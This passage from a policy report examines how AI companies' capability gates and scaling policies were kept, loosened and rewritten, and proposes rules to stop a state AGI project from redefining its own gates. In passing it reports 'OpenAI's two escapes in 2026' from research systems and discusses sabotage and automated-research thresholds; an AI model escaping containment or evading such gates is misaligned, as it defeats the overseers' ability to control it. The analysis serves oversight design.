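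The project could avoid this by starting each training run only after the board has the previous model's test results. Runs would then start every 11 months instead of every six. The delay would be expensive, but it would give managers a reason to hire more testers and set aside computers for them. Managers don't have that reason when the training dates are fixed, because a late test has no consequences for them. If the extra testers and computers cut testing to three months, the project could return to its original schedule.

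## How AI companies have kept and rewritten their own gates

Unlike the Pentagon with missile defense, AI companies set standards first, well before any model came close to the capabilities they covered. They then rewrote several as their models approached those capabilities. These voluntary safety policies are the only track record of gates that depend on what an AI model can do. The companies that write them also run most of the tests and make the decisions.

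### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy required stronger safeguards for more capable models and grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels. Under the original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if training gets ahead of the safety work.

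The gate was more detailed by the time of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect that May:

1. Staff checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to get a full assessment. That meant a fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques.
2. If so, testers assessed a version without safety training, so that refusals would not hide dangerous abilities.
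3. If they could not show that the model was well below a capability threshold, the company treated it as having crossed.
4. A model past the threshold needed the next level of safeguards. Until the security measures were ready, the company would pause training of any model at least as capable.

This gate required proof of safety, since an unclear result counted as crossing the threshold. But the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decided whether to go ahead. They first had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on the policy, but did not need the consent of either.

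Anthropic had already loosened parts of the policy in October 2024. In its review of the first year, it found that one round of tests was three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Staff had also replaced a set of autonomy tasks without making a policy update that the old text arguably required, and tests in one domain could not establish the policy's sixfold safety margin. Anthropic disclosed all this and judged the risk minimal. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the fixed margin, explaining that rushing made tests worse and that nobody could yet predict such a margin with confidence. Both reasons are believable, but a rule will not restrain a program for long if the developer relaxes it when staff fail to meet it.

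Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its third safety level on May 14, 2025, the same month it put that level's safeguards into use and first had to meet the standard. The old version covered theft by all insiders except "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version also excluded any insider who has, or can request, access to the systems that process a model's weights. Anthropic argued that someone who wanted help with a biological weapon was more likely to trick a public model than to steal one, and that few employees could steal one. That reasoning may be sound for a company worried about amateur weapon makers, but it would not suit a state AGI project, whose most likely thief is a foreign intelligence service working through someone like Klaus Fuchs.

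### What replaced the pledge

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause if safeguards were inadequate, as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow those recommendations if other companies don't.

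The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to a delay in only two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff or double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer has a significant lead |
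| All competitors at this level have strong safety measures | To delay until it matches or exceeds them |
| Competitors are close and at least one has weak safety measures | No delay, though it would "strongly consider" one |

Supporters of a state AGI project usually expect a close race with a careless rival. A project that copied these terms would have to stop only when it had little to fear from competition.

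Anthropic (2026) explained the rewrite in a post on the day it took effect. The company said test results had been less clear than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before the trials ended. Governments had also moved slowly, and the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company. In a report, RAND called the security needed against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible". Anthropic added in the policy that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

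The unclear tests do not justify dropping the pledge, because under the old policy an unclear result already counted as crossing the threshold. The argument about competitors is stronger. A company that stops for a year may lose its influence over how others build AI without making the world much safer. But Anthropic could have used the same argument in 2023, when it made the pledge. By 2025 the policy already had a footnote that let the company lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without comparable ones.

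Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Some of them concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, an Anthropic employee defended the new version but accepted that the company was responsible for the impression that it would pause on its own. A reader replied that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound them. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, also describe the old policy as a commitment to pause.

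Anthropic did withdraw a promise, as its critics say, but the policy had always allowed the board to make changes, and the company announced the withdrawal openly. It could instead have kept the pledge and defined the higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet, which would have been harder for outsiders to notice. Anthropic says it rejected that option as contrary to the policy's spirit.

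The rewrite also added some checks. Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the risks that rivals already create, the board and the trust must both approve the report. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to demand an outside review and reject the proposed reviewers. A state project could copy the rule about rivals by requiring a higher authority to approve any exception that depends on what another country is doing.

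The threshold for automated AI research has changed more quietly. Under the 2025 policy, a model crossed the first such threshold if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that ruling out a crossing was becoming difficult and subjective. Version 3.0 of the policy followed two weeks later. The July version has no entry-level researcher threshold. It recommends that developers argue that their AI systems, including less capable models, will not carry out sabotage. Anthropic says only that it expects to meet that standard.

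In July Anthropic also specified that a model meets the threshold only if AI progress speeds up overall. Suppose progress would otherwise have slowed to half its usual pace, and AI systems doing research brought it back to normal. They would have doubled the pace, but the model would not meet the threshold. Anthropic wants the threshold to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, which a steady pace does not show. The distinction is reasonable, but it means AI could do a great deal of the research before the company had to call a model "highly capable".

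### OpenAI's clause about rivals

Until April 2025, OpenAI's policy was not to release any model with more than a "medium" risk, according to Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) instead allows the release of a model with "High" abilities if safeguards reduce the risk enough. It also lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or "Critical" abilities without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and it then has to meet three conditions:

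1. The adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
2. OpenAI publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
3. Its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's, and it shares information to back this up.

OpenAI justifies the clause by arguing that once a rival has released a dangerous model, OpenAI's own safeguards can do less to reduce the world's total risk. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, responded that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". The AI critic Gary Marcus took it to mean that none of OpenAI's safety promises were "carved in stone". Others welcomed the framework's clearer categories and OpenAI's willingness to publish it.

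Several developers can each meet the condition on overall risk and still raise that risk a lot together. Suppose a rival's model carries a 1 percent yearly chance of catastrophe, and ten other developers then relax their safeguards, each adding 0.2 percentage points. Each can fairly say that its own addition is small beside the existing risk, but together they raise the total from 1 percent to 3 percent. The condition of staying more protective than the rival is also easy to meet if the rival has almost no safeguards.

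OpenAI's clause at least requires an event that OpenAI can confirm. Anthropic's 2025 footnote also covered a rival that was only about to pass a threshold, which would have to be forecast. A state project should not lower its safeguards because of a forecast, since its forecasts would rest on secret intelligence.

The revision also removed persuasion from the dangers OpenAI tracks and dropped the requirement to safety-test fine-tuned models, according to Goldman and Kahn. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, and one outside safety researcher agreed that it was hard to test before release. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said it would be troubling if companies gave risks less priority just as their models came closer to posing them.

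### When the gates held

The policies have also made companies act before they were sure of the danger. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted its third-level safeguards for some models because it could not show that the models were below the threshold. To comply, it developed better filters for questions about biological and chemical weapons, and it reported that the cost was reasonable. OpenAI took a similar approach that year when its models began to show advanced biological abilities, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

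Astra was a harder test. While OpenAI was still assessing the model's cyber abilities in August 2026, it paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Some of it was still on hold on August 18, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, designated Astra as the company's first Critical model. With the right tools, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The rollout began two days later, but Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full hacking abilities.

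The gate therefore changed how OpenAI secured and released Astra but did not prevent its use. The framework's wording allows this because one passage requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has "specified" adequate safeguards, and a company can specify a safeguard before it works. A stricter passage requires safeguards that reduce the risk enough during development. A law for a state project should contain only the stricter rule.

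OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but it was still rewriting the document two weeks before it designated Astra (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The company said it was applying tougher safeguards than before when it scaled up post-training (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework*). Revising a rule after a model has reached the gate is less suspicious if the revision makes the rule stricter.

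The clearest case of a company stopping a model is OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which meant giving up whatever the model would have earned. But that decision was about release, and gates on training have so far stopped work only briefly. OpenAI's pauses during the summer and autumn lasted weeks, so nobody knows whether a company would accept a year-long halt.

### Seven ways to redefine a gate

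A state project could avoid its gate without repealing the law behind it, by redefining the law's terms. The companies' policies show which wording is open to this.

| Redefinition | Rule that would prevent it | Cost of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Calling a run research | The gate covers every run above a set size, whatever its purpose | Large experiments wait for approval even if nobody will use the model |
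| Counting only pre-training | All computation counts, including fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and producing training data | More record-keeping, and disputes over how to compare kinds of training |
| Splitting a run | All training of the same weights since the last review counts as one run | Small updates add up until one of them needs a review |
| Treating a new model as a version | Any model whose scores rise by a set amount needs review, whatever its name | Staff have to run quick tests on every update |
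| Exempting internal use | The gate applies before anyone except the testers can use the model | Researchers wait for better tools |
| Raising a threshold when a model reaches it | A looser threshold never applies to a model already in training or testing | A mistaken threshold holds up at least one model |
| Changing the test | Testers run the old and new tests together once, and the worse result counts | Double testing, and an outdated test may block a safe model |

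Exemptions from the gate should depend on a run's size, not on whether it is called research, because a scientist's stated purpose doesn't limit what a model learns. Nearly everything an AGI project does is research, so the label could exempt almost any run. OpenAI's two escapes in 2026 both began in its research systems. Exempting small runs would still keep most experiments free of paperwork.

Counting only pre-training would leave out a growing share of a model's abilities. Anthropic's 2025 policy measured effective compute during pre-training and relied on the six-month limit to cover later improvements, because the company had no better way to measure them. Anthropic informally estimated that post-training improvements were worth a factor of three a year, or about 1.7 in six months. A model with 3.9 times the effective compute from pre-training and almost six months of such improvements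 would be nearly seven times ahead of the last assessed model without triggering an assessment.

If the gate applies to runs of more than 10²⁷ operations, a team can avoid it by splitting the training of one model into three runs of 4 × 10²⁶, which total 1.2 × 10²⁷. Applying the gate to the combined total solves this, but the total has to reset to zero after each review, or every later update would need a review too.

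The way a company classifies a model can be just as misleading. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report because it did not consider the model a frontier model. Its framework covers incremental updates if the model's abilities increase "unexpectedly", so a team that expected a large increase could argue that the rule did not apply. Developers can't know how much a model has improved until they test it, so they have to run the quick tests before deciding what kind of model it is.

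An exemption for internal use would be the most damaging, since a state project might use its models only internally. Anthropic's July 2026 policy covers internal models, but it gives the company 30 days to publish an analysis after determining that a model already in use poses much greater risks. That deadline helps the public but doesn't prevent the model from being used before it is reviewed. A gate before internal use could mean losing a lot of work. If a new model would make 1,000 researchers 10 percent more productive, the project would lose 300 weeks of one person's work, or about six years, during a three-week review. The board could reduce this loss by approving a few low-risk uses first.

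Changes to thresholds and tests are harder to judge because some of them are improvements. In 2024 Anthropic decided that a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own would prompt further tests instead of automatically triggering stronger safeguards, because it had come to believe that the original threshold was too low to justify those safeguards. It also stopped listing its tests in advance, since its most accurate ones changed too often. A fixed list would have committed it to poor tests, but without one, outsiders cannot tell whether the company chose a test because it was accurate or because the model would pass.

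### A 59-fold increase without a review

The choice of baseline can make a gate ineffective even if nobody changes a definition. Suppose a project must hold a review whenever effective compute rises fourfold, and its engineers build three new models, each with 3.9 times the effective compute of the one before. In the table, the first reviewed model's effective compute is set to 1.

| New model | Effective compute | Compared with the previous model | Compared with the last reviewed model |
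|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.9 | 3.9 times, no review | 3.9 times, no review |
| Second | 15.2 | 3.9 times, no review | 15.2 times, review |
| Third | 59.3 | 3.9 times, no review | 3.9 times, no review |

If the law compares each model with its predecessor, effective compute rises 59-fold without a review, and could keep rising this way indefinitely. If the law compares each model with the last one reviewed, the second model triggers a review and becomes the baseline for the third. Anthropic's 2025 policy used this safer baseline. The same reasoning led Congress to keep the original baseline for weapon costs.

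The law should also require the review before a training run starts, based on the run's planned size. The second model would reach four times the baseline about a quarter of the way through its training. If the project measured it only after the run ended, reviewers would face a finished model 15 times ahead of anything they had examined.

A review deadline is a useful backup. Anthropic estimated that effective compute grew about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, the three steps would take about 14 months, and a rule requiring a review every six months would force two reviews even with the wrong baseline. At 1,000-fold a year, the pace Anthropic's 2025 policy counted as dramatic acceleration, the steps would take about seven months, and the same rule would force only one review.

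Effective compute is an estimate, so engineers could report 3.9 when the true figure was 4.5. If the true figure might be 20 percent higher than the reported one, the project could hold a review whenever the reported figure passed 3.3. Reviews would be more frequent, but a slightly low estimate would no longer prevent one.

Under Anthropic's July 2026 policy, the company analyzes a newly released model, in addition to its regular reports, if it judges the model "significantly more capable" than all those it has analyzed before. The policy sets no fixed multiple of effective compute, so it can cover advances that effective compute misses. However, the company makes that judgment itself, and an outsider cannot check it as easily as a number.

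### Telling an honest revision from an evasion

Any AI policy will need revision, and a project that could never change its thresholds would eventually apply bad ones. Who revises a rule, when they do it and what reasons they record all help show whether the change is honest.

| Anthropic's revision | Timing | Recorded reason | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024: tests every six months instead of three | After one round of tests was late | Rushed tests were worse | The company relaxed a rule it had just missed |
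| May 2025: more insiders excluded from the security standard | The month it first applied the safeguards | Theft by insiders adds little to the risk | The narrower standard was easier to meet |
| February 2026: no general pledge to pause | Before models reached the higher safety levels | Competition, unclear tests and slow governments | The company had found one threshold hard to rule out |
| July 2026: overall AI progress has to speed up | After discussion of how to apply the threshold | It should capture runaway self-improvement | AI can do much more research before it counts |

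None of these changes was secret, and each had a stated reason. The insider change had the worst timing, because Anthropic could already see what the old wording would require of it. The February rewrite came earlier relative to the rules it removed but had much larger consequences.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The same two officials decide whether the company's risk assessments are adequate. They have the same conflict of interest as a program office that sets its own thresholds, so a state project's managers should only be able to propose changes.

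Officials will sometimes learn that a test is flawed only after a model crosses its threshold. Suppose the threshold for biological risk is 80 percent on a written exam, and a model scores 90 percent. Experts then show that people who score 90 percent on the same exam still fail in the laboratory. If officials could not change a test after seeing a result, they would have to keep using a misleading exam, but if the project could discard the result, its leaders would be tempted to look for faults only in tests whose thresholds a model has crossed.

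The board could require evidence that does not come from the model, such as the laboratory record of people who took the exam. It could also ask whether officials would have made the same change if the model had scored 70 percent. The high score would still count until the model had taken the new test, so the model would need the stronger safeguards until then. The delay might prove unnecessary, but it would affect only one model.

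A useful record of a rule change shows the old and new wording side by side, as Anthropic does for many of its versions. It should also list every recent model that would get a different result under the new rule. Anthropic called its April 2026 changes "mostly clarificatory" but acknowledged that the new definition of automated research made some substantive changes. A list of affected models would let readers judge how much had changed without relying on the company's description.

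### Checks that a secret program would lack

Publishing a policy lets outsiders find faults in it. After Anthropic released version 3.0 of its scaling policy, readers pointed out that the threshold for automated research could mean either faster progress in AI or more productive researchers, and the company clarified it within six weeks. In a classified project, only people with the right clearance could notice such an ambiguity, and most of them would work for the project.

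Reporters can question a company's account of itself. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for the Preparedness Framework in July 2026, which OpenAI disputes. OpenAI had to answer the report in public, whereas a secret project could reorganize its safety staff without anyone outside knowing.

Rival AI companies copy each other's safeguards. Within months of Anthropic's first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones, and OpenAI acknowledges in its 2025 framework that its reports on abilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. Anthropic now promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's clearly better safeguard if it can do so at similar cost. A secret program would have no known peer to compare itself with, and its managers would mostly hear about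 foreign rivals as a reason to hurry.

Companies also have to obey laws that they cannot waive. OpenAI's governance framework (OpenAI, 2026) explains how the company's practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. It uses the computation thresholds in the law, which OpenAI cannot change by rewriting its Preparedness Framework. California could hardly enforce its law against a classified federal program, and Congress might exempt the program from federal rules, as the FRONTIER Act would do for risks from lawful federal activity.

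Employees are a further check. Anthropic promises not to use contracts to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public, but someone who disclosed classified information to raise such concerns could go to prison. Anthropic's policy also requires it to give each unredacted risk report to at least 200 employees. Until July 2026 it had to share the reports with all staff who had regular clearance, but the company decided that some of the contents were too sensitive for so many people. A state project would have stronger reasons to limit access, so its law should set a minimum number of readers and include some who do not work for the project's managers.
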